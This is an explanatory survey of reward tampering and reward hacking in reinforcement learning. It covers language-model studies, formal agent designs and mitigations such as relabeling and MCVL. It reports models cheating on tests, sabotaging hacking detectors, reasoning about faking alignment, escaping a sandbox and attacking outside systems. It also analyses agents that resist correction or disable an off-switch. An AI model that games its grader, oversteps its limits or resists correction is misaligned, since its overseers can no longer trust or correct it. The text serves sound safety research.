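The researchers didn't train the model on the final task, so none of this tampering led to an update. The rate measures a tendency carried over from other tasks, and repeating the test would not increase it. Training on that task would have reinforced each successful edit and could have made the behavior common. The same is true of any evaluation without a later update, even if the model edits a real grader and receives a perfect score.

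Low cheating rates in current evaluations are encouraging for the same reason. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the security startup Gray Swan, which gave released models opportunities to cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, while several other companies' models had rates above 10%. But if a later training run rewarded cheating, even a rate of 0.8% would give it examples to reinforce.

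In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) used coding tasks from Anthropic's actual training. They first gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on such tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the tests by any means. Other misbehavior increased sharply around the time cheating became common. In 12% of trials in one evaluation, the model tried to sabotage code for detecting reward hacking. It also reasoned about pretending to be aligned, although training had rewarded neither behavior.

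Cheating learned on one task can also take a different form on another. Khalifa and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles, where it learned to disable the checks, and then gave it standard programming problems. Of its solutions that passed the visible tests, 38% cheated, up from 3% before the researchers had trained it at all. This time it cheated by writing the expected answers to visible tests directly into its code. It had apparently learned something broader than a single command, but that could be "make the tests pass" just as well as "get reward".

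In a larger experiment that produced more extreme behavior, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that were vulnerable to reward hacking (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, 2026). In simulations, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its restricted environment, attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key, and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. Before this training, the model never carried out unauthorized attacks in the same simulations.

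Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader to satisfy, and Qi and colleagues found no evidence of research sabotage or self-preservation. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* notes that Hacker-Opus refused to help with a terrorist plot when asked in the ordinary way, but could be made to help when its prompt announced grading and a grader was clearly visible. In the earlier production experiment, however, misbehavior spread beyond graded tasks. Rewarding cheating can therefore affect a model's behavior elsewhere, but how far the effect spreads varies between training setups.

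Hacker-Opus was trained on environments deliberately chosen for their faults. Ordinary training contains fewer faulty environments, but it still has some. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), a Japanese news report, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 after finding signs of reward hacking. In April, it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and reviewed the environments. More than 10% had problems, including reward hacking, broken tasks and configuration errors.

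### Whether reward becomes the model's goal

These results raise the question of whether the updates strengthen a habit of tampering or a general pursuit of reward. A model with a habit repeats what has worked before, while a model that pursues reward may look for new ways to tamper before any of them has been rewarded.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Alex Turner, 2022) argues that training an agent with reward need not make reward its goal. In one example, a person rewards a robot for putting trash in a can. Just before the reward, the robot is processing information about the trash, so the update strengthens that processing. The robot may later understand that a button delivers the reward, but thoughts about the button have never led to reward, so training has given it no particular reason to seize the button.

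Training that selects for high reward doesn't have to produce agents that want reward. Turner argues that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors reaching red objects as strongly as reaching the goal. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproductive success without making it their main aim. This argument doesn't show that the alternatives are more likely than a reward-seeking agent, and Turner accepts that thoughts about reward can become stronger if they often come before reward.

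Critics reply that pretrained language models can think about how they will be graded from the start of reinforcement learning. *Demand Characteristics: A Threat Model for Reward-Seeking* compares them to participants in a psychology experiment who guess its purpose and adjust their behavior. Their pretraining data includes text about reward models and alignment tests, so they can reason about what a grader will reward. If that reasoning leads to highly rewarded answers, reinforcement learning strengthens it.

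Turner accepted much of this in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), and withdrew the earlier argument that a system won't know about reward early in training. Turner still predicted that reinforcement learning would not spontaneously produce a system whose main aim is its reward signal, and cited the rarity of tampering in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* as support. That rarity is weak evidence about longer training, because the model was never trained on the task where it could edit its reward.

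Critics also point out that a model-free update can produce a policy that responds to reward without further updates. Suppose a network chooses between two levers and receives its recent rewards as input. During training, the lever that gives reward changes from time to time. REINFORCE can teach the network to switch levers after several pulls without reward, and the network will still do this once training ends and its weights are fixed. A network without this input would keep pulling the same lever. A simple update rule therefore doesn't limit the learned policy to simple habits, and a model can look for reward within an evaluation even though the evaluation doesn't update its weights.

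High rates of tampering don't show whether a model tampers out of habit or in pursuit of reward, because both look the same wherever tampering increases reward. Inflated self-grades and rewritten tests fit either explanation. For the rewritten tests, Wu and Tang also examined the models' internal activations. Tampering attempts scored higher than non-tampering ones about 97% of the time on a pattern they associated with taking shortcuts. A pattern for awareness of being evaluated rose moderately in one model and stayed mostly flat in the other.

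Wu and Tang conclude that the models represented tampering mainly as an opportunistic shortcut. This would favor the habit account, but some of the sentences they used to identify the shortcut pattern describe maximizing a score by gaming a metric, so the pattern could also reflect a pursuit of reward.

A better test changes what a model believes about its grader and checks whether its behavior changes to match. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does this by fine-tuning models on invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy of a model was taught that its grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy was taught the reverse. The contrast matters because a model taught only about the grader might assume that everyone else wanted the same thing.

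The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In the test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The rates of broken promises were:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
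|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version changed its behavior to fit its beliefs about the grader, whereas a fixed habit of completing tasks would have produced similar rates in both columns. In coding tests with harmless preferences, such as which type of quotation mark to use, the models also tended to follow the grader more as training went on. Their responses to conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to its grader in particular, rather than to instructions or authority in general.

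Training that rewards cheating can strengthen this tendency. Højmark and colleagues compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the reward-hacking version. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that a Kimi K2.5 model trained to reward-hack changed far less. It adds that a model can cheat out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about reward.

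These experiments contradict the idea that model-free training can produce only habits unrelated to reward, but they don't show that reward is the model's final goal. A model might satisfy its grader in order to avoid modification or to protect some other aim. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it pursues reward as a final goal or as a means to something else. Reading the model's reasoning may not be enough to tell which it is doing. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model whose reasoning about what its testers wanted became so layered that it allowed almost any interpretation.

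Goals close to reward would also produce much of the same behavior. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several such motivations are at least as plausible as a desire for reward itself. A commenter on Turner's 2025 post suggests that o3 wants to "solve the task" in a sense that includes tampering with test code, but would not short-circuit its reward if it could. One of Højmark and colleagues' examples is hard to reconcile with that suggestion. A user asked a late version of o3 for an odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. The researchers selected this example by hand, so it does not show how often such behavior occurs.

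The strongest support for Turner's account of the update comes from experiments that still reward cheating but change how the model understands it. In the 2025 production experiment, when one version of the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but most of the other misbehavior didn't appear. When Khalifa and colleagues told a model to exploit the loophole during training and later removed the instruction, cheating nearly disappeared. A model's understanding of a rewarded action therefore partly determines what it learns from the reward. The critics' argument relies on the same mechanism, since a model that understands its action as satisfying a grader can learn to satisfy graders.

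Turner's 2025 post also set conditions for refuting its prediction. After standard reinforcement learning, a system would have to choose higher reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings, and also try to influence the reward signal itself. Hacker-Opus comes closest to meeting these conditions, since it was trained with reinforcement learning on production environments, tampered with its reward in simulations, and reasoned about satisfying the grader. However, its researchers had selected those environments because they were hackable, and tampering in some simulations doesn't show that it consistently prefers reward across varied settings.

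## Scoring the same behavior by the reward function from before the tampering

Tampering scores well because standard reinforcement learning scores each later step with the reward function in place at that step. A designer can instead score those steps with the function in place when the agent chose its action. Everitt and colleagues analyze this change of objective for agents that plan with a model. The change removes the direct benefit of overwriting the reward function, but some versions of it give the agent a reason to resist correction.

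### Two ways to score later steps

Suppose an agent chooses an action at step $k$. Future-reward optimization scores what follows as

$$\sum_{t \ge k} \gamma^{\,t-k}\, R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

and current-reward-function optimization scores it as

$$\sum_{t \ge k} \gamma^{\,t-k}\, R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

The two formulas differ only in the subscript on $\Theta$. (Everitt and colleagues use plain sums. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes the formulas match the button example.)

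The subscript matters because $\Theta_k$ is already in place when step $k$ begins. The agent acts, $\Theta_k$ scores the result, and then the environment moves on to $S_{k+1}$ and $\Theta_{k+1}$. An action at step $k$ can therefore change $\Theta_{k+1}$ and every function after it, but not $\Theta_k$. Under future-reward optimization, the action can raise the total score either by improving later events or by making the later functions return higher rewards. Under current-reward-function optimization, changing the later functions doesn't raise the total, because the sum doesn't contain them.

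Pressing the button may destroy the program that implemented $\Theta_k$. This doesn't matter to an agent that plans, because it predicts later states and scores them before it acts. The agent does need what Everitt and colleagues call query access, meaning that it can get a reward from the reward function for any predicted state without visiting that state. They expect this to be feasible in many applications, since the reward function is usually a computer program, but the program has to be able to read the agent's predictions.

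The table shows the results of applying both objectives to the button example. It also includes a version in which the agent gives up no reward by pressing, because it can press with one hand while it works and still earn the reward of 1 at step one.

| Version and objective | Press | Work | Press minus work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing costs a step of work, future-reward | 0 + 9 + 8.1 = 17.1 | 2.71 | +14.39 |
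| Pressing costs a step of work, current function | 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 | 2.71 | −1.00 |
| Pressing is free, future-reward | 1 + 9 + 8.1 = 18.1 | 2.71 | +15.39 |
| Pressing is free, current function | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 | 2.71 | 0 |

In both versions, changing the objective removes the inflation and leaves only the reward the agent loses by pressing. If it loses none, the agent is indifferent between pressing and not pressing.

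Scoring behavior by the original reward function removes the reward for tampering without penalizing it. An indifferent agent may still press the button, depending on how it breaks ties, and it will press every time if doing so has even a small side benefit, such as saving 0.01 of effort.

A designer could add a penalty for changing the reward function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, point out that penalizing every change an agent makes to itself would also discourage useful ones, such as a change that makes the agent compute faster while behaving the same way. It may be hard to write a penalty that spares only the useful changes.

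### The current function moves

At step two, the agent chooses again, and the current reward function is now $\Theta_2$. If the agent pressed at step one, by accident or because of a tie, $\Theta_2$ is the altered function. Working at steps two and three then scores 10 + 9 = 19, where the original function would give 1.9. The agent makes the same choice under either function, because the altered one still rewards work in this example.

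Suppose instead that the altered function gives a reward of 10 per step for idling and 0 for working. After a press, current-reward-function optimization scores idling at 19 and working at 0, so the agent stops working. An agent that scored every step by the original function would keep working, since that function scores working at 1.9 and idling at 0. Current-reward-function optimization gives the agent no reason to press before the function changes, but it doesn't restore the original behavior afterward.

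Everitt and colleagues note that an agent that always used the original reward function would depend on some memory of it. That memory is also part of the world, so an action can alter it. From then on, the agent optimizes its current memory of the initial function, which leads to much the same analysis. Fixing the function permanently also preserves any mistake the designer made in it, while an agent that adopts the current function will follow a correction.

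### Agents that consider or ignore the change

An agent may undo its own earlier work because the objective can change from one step to the next. If the reward function changes from rewarding both rocks and diamonds to rewarding only diamonds, the agent may spend the first part of an episode pushing rocks into the goal area and the rest clearing them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency, or TI, and distinguish two ways of planning under it.

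A TI-considering agent predicts how its later choices will change if its reward function changes. It plans backward from the last step, working out what it would choose there in every possible state and under every possible reward function. It then moves back one step and treats those later choices as fixed. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if all its later choices will also maximize its current reward function. It finds the best complete plan under that function, takes only the first action, and plans again at the next step with whatever reward function it has by then.

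If the altered function rewards idling, the two agents value the free button differently. The TI-considering agent predicts that it will idle after a press. Pressing is then worth 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 by the original function, which is 1.71 less than working without pressing, so the agent does not press. The TI-ignoring agent assumes that it will keep working after a press, so it values both choices at 2.71. If it happens to press, it will idle for the rest of the episode and incur a loss that it did not plan for.

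The rocks-and-diamonds grid shows the cost of protecting a reward function. The weights there start out wrong, at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds, and the agent can flip them itself or have them corrected at the user's square. With two rocks and one diamond within reach, the agents end up as follows:

| Agent | What it does | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (future-reward) | Flips the diamond weight to +1 and pushes everything into the goal area | −1 |
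| TI-considering | Leaves the weights alone, stays off the user's square and delivers both rocks | −2 |
| TI-ignoring, before a correction | Delivers both rocks, neither seeking nor avoiding the user's square | −2 |
| TI-ignoring, after a correction | Removes the rocks and delivers the diamond | +1 |

The TI-considering agent stays off the user's square because it predicts what it would do after a correction. It would fill the goal area with one diamond and no rocks, which scores −1 per step under its present reward function, compared with 2 for two rocks. That loss of 3 points per step is enough to justify a long detour or, if the grid allowed it, blocking the user's way. The agent never tampers, but it does worse than the standard agent by the intended function because it preserves a function that is wrong.

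The TI-ignoring agent expects to keep delivering rocks whether or not it crosses the user's square, so it takes the shortest route. If that route crosses the square, the mistake is corrected and the agent starts collecting diamonds; otherwise, the mistake remains. The agent is also indifferent to the squares that hold the weights, so it may flip a weight by accident if its route crosses one of those squares.

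Resistance to change is useful against accidents and attackers. A TI-considering agent, unlike a TI-ignoring one, has a reason to guard its reward function against both. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent can combine self-protection with openness to correction only if it can tell which changes come from the user. An agent can also end up protecting a reward function that has already been altered. If a TI-considering agent has somehow pressed the button that makes its function reward idling, it has a reason to keep the designer from restoring the original, since it would then go back to working, which the altered function rates at 0.

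An agent that doesn't resist correction may also fail to help with it. Everitt and colleagues describe a TI-ignoring agent that can start a diamond-making process that is hard to stop. Even if the agent can predict that the user wants only a million diamonds and will change the reward function after that, it starts the process because its current function rewards every diamond. The user can then correct the agent freely, but the process keeps making diamonds.

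### What the result assumes

Everitt and colleagues work out what an agent has reason to influence by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show which variables directly affect which others. The agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to a reward it is optimizing. With future-reward optimization, such a path runs from the press through $\Theta_2$ to the reward at step two. Scoring by $\Theta_1$ removes the arrow from $\Theta_2$ to that reward.

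The press can still affect the score from $\Theta_1$ through a longer path. It changes $\Theta_2$, which changes the agent's next action and therefore the later states that $\Theta_1$ scores. This path gives a TI-considering agent its reason to protect its reward function. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its next action will follow $\Theta_1$, which removes this path. Other paths remain, and a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its later reward functions only if three assumptions rule them out.

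The reward function has to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. Suppose a trading partner can read the agent's code and deals only with agents whose reward function values keeping promises. Installing such a function would then bring in trade directly, and the agent's present function could rate that result highly. Everitt and colleagues mention research on agents that can read each other's code, for which changing their own reward function can be essential to making a good contract.

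The function must also be state-based, meaning that it scores events in the world and doesn't take later reward functions as input. The rule "give whatever reward the function in force gives" violates this requirement. If $\Theta_k$ is that rule, $R(S_t; \Theta_k)$ equals $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ at every step, so the two objectives are identical and pressing is worth 17.1 again.

Finally, later reward functions must be uninformative, meaning the agent can't learn anything useful about the world from them that it can't already learn from the state. Suppose the user knows a bridge is out and lowers the reward for delivering diamonds across it. The agent can't see the bridge, so the new function helps it plan even if it still pursues its old objective. This gives the agent a reason to influence when and how the user updates the function, even though it isn't trying to raise its reward by changing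 how events are rated.

Even if all three assumptions hold, an agent can still feed false inputs to an intact reward function or exploit a badly written one.

### Where the idea came from

Everitt and colleagues trace the method to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who may have been the first to encounter the problem. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the utility function that defines its goal, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program may replace its utility function only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one.

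This rule protects the utility function but does not by itself prevent reward tampering. The typical utility function in Schmidhuber's design adds up the expected rewards, which the machine receives as inputs. Inflating those inputs therefore raises utility, and the machine can do this without first rewriting its goal. Schmidhuber considers a task in which the machine earns the most by activating a pleasure center repeatedly, as fast as possible, and remarks that it might then delete most of its software, including the part that searches for proofs.

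In 2011, the researcher Daniel Dewey proposed the observation-utility maximizer, an agent that applies a utility function to the future it predicts. A reinforcement learner instead tries to predict the rewards it will receive. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) presents the change as striking because an advanced reinforcement learner works against each measure designers try to stop it from tampering, but the problem vanishes once the agent evaluates outcomes itself.

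Demski and Garrabrant add that it is still hard to specify how such an agent should learn its utility function from people. For example, the agent might give people a drug that makes its job easier. It would then be tampering with the people whose preferences define its goal rather than with the reward signal.

An agent can also tamper with the inputs to its utility function. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave four theoretical agents a "delusion box" that let them change their own observations. The box undermined the utility functions of the reinforcement-learning, goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, while the knowledge-seeking agent behaved as intended. Keeping the goal unmodified therefore doesn't prevent tampering if the goal is to see certain observations.

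Hibbard (2011) proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* that a self-modifying agent won't choose to change its utility function if it judges the future by its current one and predicts its later choices correctly. In the proof, the agent modifies itself only when this strictly increases the value of its plans, so ties never lead to a change. Everitt, Filan and colleagues credit both Hibbard and an earlier paper by Orseau and Ring with definitions of such an agent equivalent to their own.

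Everitt, Filan and colleagues then compared that agent with two faulty designs. In one of their examples, a chess program has a bug in its text interface that allows a suitably worded "move" to replace the program's utility function with one that always returns 1.

A hedonistic agent scores the future by its later utility functions. If utilities range from 0 to 1, it does best by replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1, because this guarantees the largest possible total however badly it then acts.

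An "ignorant" agent uses the current function but assumes that its later behavior will not change, as a TI-ignoring agent does. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that such an agent values a plan the same with or without the replacement, so it might damage itself by accident.

A "realistic" agent also predicts how changing its utility function would change its behavior. It sees that it would win fewer games afterward, so it leaves the function alone. The theorem covers every optimal policy of such an agent, including those that break ties arbitrarily, which makes it stronger than Hibbard's result. But the realistic agent will also resist a designer who wants to correct its utility function, and the theorem doesn't rule out the agent altering the chessboard program so that lost games look like wins.

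### SARSA and Q-learning

All these agents predict the consequences of their actions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some model-free algorithms may handle a change of objective in similar ways, with some forms of SARSA resembling a TI-considering agent and Q-learning a TI-ignoring one. SARSA is a value-based method that moves its estimate toward

$$r_t + \gamma\, Q(S_{t+1}, A_{t+1})$$

where $A_{t+1}$ is the agent's next action. Q-learning uses the highest-valued next action instead, whether or not the agent takes it. If a changed reward function leads the agent to act differently later, those actions enter SARSA's estimates but not Q-learning's.

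The free button illustrates the suggestion. Suppose again that the altered function pays 10 for idling and nothing for working, and that the agent idles after a press. Suppose also that a separate set of Q-values learns only from rewards calculated by the original function, and that occasional exploration has shown what working after a press is worth by that function. The estimates at step one are then:

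| Update and source of the rewards | Press | Work |
|---|---|---|
| SARSA, original function | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 2.71 |
| Q-learning, original function | 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Either method, observed rewards | 1 + 0.9 × 19 = 18.1 | 2.71 |

With rewards from the original function, SARSA learns to avoid the button and Q-learning is indifferent to it, just like the corresponding planning agents. With observed rewards, both learn to press it. SARSA and Q-learning differ only in which later actions their estimates assume, so choosing one over the other doesn't turn future-reward optimization into current-reward-function optimization. For that, someone has to give the learner rewards from the original function instead of the observed ones.

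The most direct evidence for the suggestion comes from research on agents whose actions are overridden. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies settings in which the executed action can differ from the one the policy chose, for example because a supervisor intervened. Overriding an agent's actions resembles changing its objective in one respect, since the agent's later actions no longer follow its present plan.

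Langlois and Everitt distinguish two versions of Sarsa for settings where an agent's actions can be overridden. Empirical Sarsa updates toward the value of the next action that was actually executed. Virtual Sarsa instead uses a next action drawn from the unmodified policy, even if a different action was executed. They proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the values that would be correct if no action were ever overridden. Empirical Sarsa takes later overrides into account, but it chooses its current action as if that action will go through. A TI-considering agent similarly predicts changes in its later choices while treating its present choice as its own.

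The algorithms were tested in a small environment with a supervisor. The agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. Completing the task earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent enters reality, the supervisor first runs the agent's policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, with a penalty of 3 points.

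Each algorithm settled on the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The last column gives the average reward per episode that follows from these rules:

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
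| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept entering the place where the supervisor intervened, while Empirical Sarsa learned to avoid it. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those with high total reward, found a policy that behaves well in simulation but in reality exploits the flaw in the reward. Langlois and Everitt consider the low-scoring agents arguably preferable here, because their behavior makes that flaw obvious to the supervisor.

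The same split appeared in simplified versions of Leike and colleagues' off-switch and whisky environments. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off-switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. An algorithm that ignores overrides does not resist interruption, but it also does not account for the whisky making its later moves random.

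These results show that SARSA and Q-learning behave differently because their updates use different next actions. Leike and colleagues had given the common explanation that SARSA is on-policy, which means that it estimates the value of the policy it is following, while Q-learning is off-policy. But Virtual Sarsa is also on-policy, and it behaves like Q-learning.

The result also depends on which action the experimenter records. If the whisky agent's updates credited the move it had chosen and treated the random stumble as part of the environment, Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky. When the reward function changes instead, the agent chooses its later actions itself, so there is no separate intended action to record. A designer who wants Q-learning's indifference to the change has to keep values for the old function and update them with the action that the old function would favor.

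The proofs also have limits that matter for large systems. They cover only learners that store a separate value for each state and action, and they require the agent to keep executing every action in every state. Ordinary random exploration can't guarantee this when something overrides the agent's choices. Empirical Sarsa may also have no stable solution. Langlois and Everitt give an example in which the environment overrides an action only when the policy chooses it with certainty, so no policy is consistent with its estimated values.

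The reward function in these experiments stays the same. An override changes what the agent does, but the learner still receives accurate rewards for the actions taken. Pressing the button, by contrast, changes the rewards themselves.

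## Making a model-free learner use the earlier reward function

A planning agent can score a button press with the original reward function because it evaluates the press before acting. A model-free learner has to press the button before it can observe the reward. By step two, the press has overwritten the reward function, and the learner receives a reward of 10. It can't tell from this reward that the original function would have given 1, and querying the current function would also return 10. To recover the 1, the learner needs access to the original function somewhere the press didn't affect, a stored copy of it, or an approximation fitted to earlier rewards.

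Everitt, Kumar and Hutter noted in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (DeepMind, 2019) that designers could probably convert most model-based algorithms to current-reward-function optimization fairly easily, but that model-free algorithms may be harder to convert.

### Relabeling stored experience

If a Q-learner keeps its transitions in a replay buffer, a designer with a copy of the original function can relabel them. This means replacing each stored reward with the one that the original function gives for the same events. The table shows the effect for one pressing episode, replayed from the last step to the first with a step size of 1:

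| Stored transition | Observed reward | Learned value | Relabeled reward | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work at step 3, after a press | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Work at step 2, after a press | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 |
| Press at step 1 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 19 = 17.1 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 |

Working from the start is worth 2.71 in both cases, so relabeling reverses the ranking. Q-learning still passes later rewards back to the press, but those rewards are no longer inflated.

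Researchers already relabel experience for other purposes. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), an agent stores each transition under the goal it was pursuing and again under other goals, such as the one it reached by the end of the episode. A failed attempt at one goal then becomes a successful example for another. This works because the goal affects the agent's actions but not how the environment responds to them. A reward function has the same property if it is private in Everitt and colleagues' sense.

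Relabeling also requires the learner to have access to the correct reward for any stored state under any goal, which Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) call oracle access in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*. They add that relabeled experience is off-policy, because an agent pursuing the other goal would have acted differently. Q-learning can use such data, but REINFORCE needs episodes from the policy it is updating. With only one policy and one task, though, a designer could rescore each new episode before the REINFORCE update, which would then use 1.71 as the return for pressing.

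*PEBBLE* (2021), a method for learning from human feedback, relabels all of the agent's past experience whenever its learned reward model changes. Otherwise the buffer would mix rewards from several versions of the model, which can make learning unstable. *PEBBLE* relabels with the newest version, which in the button example would be the altered function. Pressing the button would still lose, by 17.1 to 27.1, as it does when the altered function stays in force permanently. Scoring the whole buffer with any single function removes the gain from switching functions, but the choice of function still affects what the agent learns to do. If the altered function rewarded idling, relabeling with it would teach the agent to idle, while relabeling with the original would keep it working.

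The stored copy then needs the protection that the reward function lacked, because an agent that can overwrite the copy can inflate relabeled rewards just as it inflated observed ones. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting a reward function will keep working as agents become more capable, and protecting the copy relies on the same kind of defense.

### Separate values for rocks and diamonds

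The 2019 post also describes a model-free agent that needs no copy of an old reward function, because it learns about the things the function counts. As in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, the rules of the agent's grid world are written in words that can be pushed. At first, the rules give reward for diamonds, as the user wants. But the grid has more rocks than diamonds, so the agent gets the highest observed reward by pushing the reward word to change the rule and then collecting rocks.

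The agent learns one value function for the number of diamonds in the goal area and another for the number of rocks. It maximizes whichever one matches the current reward description. Pushing the word delivers no diamonds, so it gets no credit under the diamond value function, which is the one the agent is maximizing when it decides whether to push.

In the experiments, a standard learner quickly learned to tamper and collected more observed reward. The agent with two value functions didn't tamper and was much better at collecting diamonds. The post shows both results in graphs, without numbers. If the second agent accidentally pushes the word, it can switch to collecting rocks, as current-reward-function optimization implies.

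*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a general form of this idea, although its purpose is to reuse learning across tasks. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features $\phi_i$, such as the two counts, with weights $w_i$. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the Q-value is then the same weighted sum of separate predictions:

$$r = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\,\psi_i^\pi(s,a)$$

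Here $\psi_i^\pi$ is the discounted total of feature $i$ that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. A model-free method can learn each $\psi_i^\pi$ as it would learn a Q-value, with the feature in place of the reward. Tampering with the weights doesn't affect these predictions, so a designer who has kept the earlier weights can multiply them by the predictions to recover the earlier function's score.

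The method works only if the reward is a weighted sum of parts that the designer can name in advance. Suppose the reward is 1 when the goal area holds both a rock and a diamond, and 0 otherwise. No pair of weights on the rock and diamond counts reproduces this reward. The best compromise gives each object a weight of 1/3 and is off by 1/3 whenever at least one object is there. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) notes that the error in the Q-values grows with the distance between the true reward and its best linear approximation. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 1/3 per step can shift a Q-value by up to 3.3. A reward that comes from a person's approval may have no obvious parts.

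The weighted sum is also valid only when all the predictions are about the same policy. For example, if the agent has time to deliver either one rock or one diamond, the best achievable count is 1 for each, but no policy achieves a total of 2. The 2019 agent could avoid this problem because its reward description selected one value function instead of combining several.

The counts must also be accurate, since the diamond value function would credit fake diamonds too.

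The number of parts is less of an obstacle. Matthews and colleagues trained a network that outputs values for 512 goals at once in a survival game, which was only 34% slower than learning about a single goal. Relabeling every transition separately for each goal was 264 times slower than their method. But the network did worse than an ordinary one on some easy goals, because it has to represent all 512 without receiving the agent's current goal as input.

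### Screening new experience

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents MCVL, a method that wraps around an off-policy value-based learner and controls which new transitions enter its replay buffer. MCVL evaluates each transition by the behavior that learning from it would produce. It needs neither a stored reward function nor a list of that function's parts.

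The learner keeps its usual Q-values and also trains a reward model $\hat R(s,a)$ to predict the observed reward. Both start from a set of transitions that contain no tampering. When a new transition arrives, MCVL compares its reward with the model's prediction. If the two are within a threshold of each other (0.05 in the gridworlds, where rewards were scaled to lie between −1 and 1), MCVL adds the transition directly to the buffer.

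If the reward is surprising, MCVL makes two copies of the learner and trains both for the same number of updates, between 500 and 7,500 in the gridworlds. One copy trains on the existing buffer, and the other trains on the same buffer with the new transition added to every batch. The actual learner doesn't change while the copies train.

MCVL then runs both resulting policies from the same starting states and scores them with the actual learner's estimates, which it holds fixed:

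$$\hat G_n = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\,\hat R(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^n\,Q(s_n,a_n)$$

The sum is the total predicted reward over $n$ steps, and the last term estimates the value of everything after that. MCVL averages this score over several runs of each policy. If the policy that learned from the new transition scores at least as high as the other, the transition enters the buffer. Otherwise, MCVL discards it and resets the environment.

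In the button example, suppose the reward model predicts 1 for working and 0 for pressing. A press earns 0, as predicted, and enters the buffer. Working at step two then earns 10 instead of the predicted 1, which triggers a check. The copy that trains on this transition learns that pressing leads to a reward of 10, so it starts to press. The fixed estimates value its episodes at 1.71 and the other copy's at 2.71, so MCVL rejects the transition. This result depends on the reward model predicting 1 for work after a press, which its starting data didn't include.

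Resetting the environment keeps MCVL from accepting a second inflated reward. If the episode continued, work at step three would also earn 10, but the buffer would no longer hold the step-two transition that links that reward to the press. Neither copy would learn to press, so their scores could tie and MCVL would accept the transition. Opryshko and colleagues added the reset because they saw missed detections of this kind in preliminary experiments.

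The first version of the method compared a single forecast policy with the current policy. The forecast policy sometimes scored higher just because it had trained longer and become better at the task. Training two copies for the same length of time isolates the effect of the new transition.

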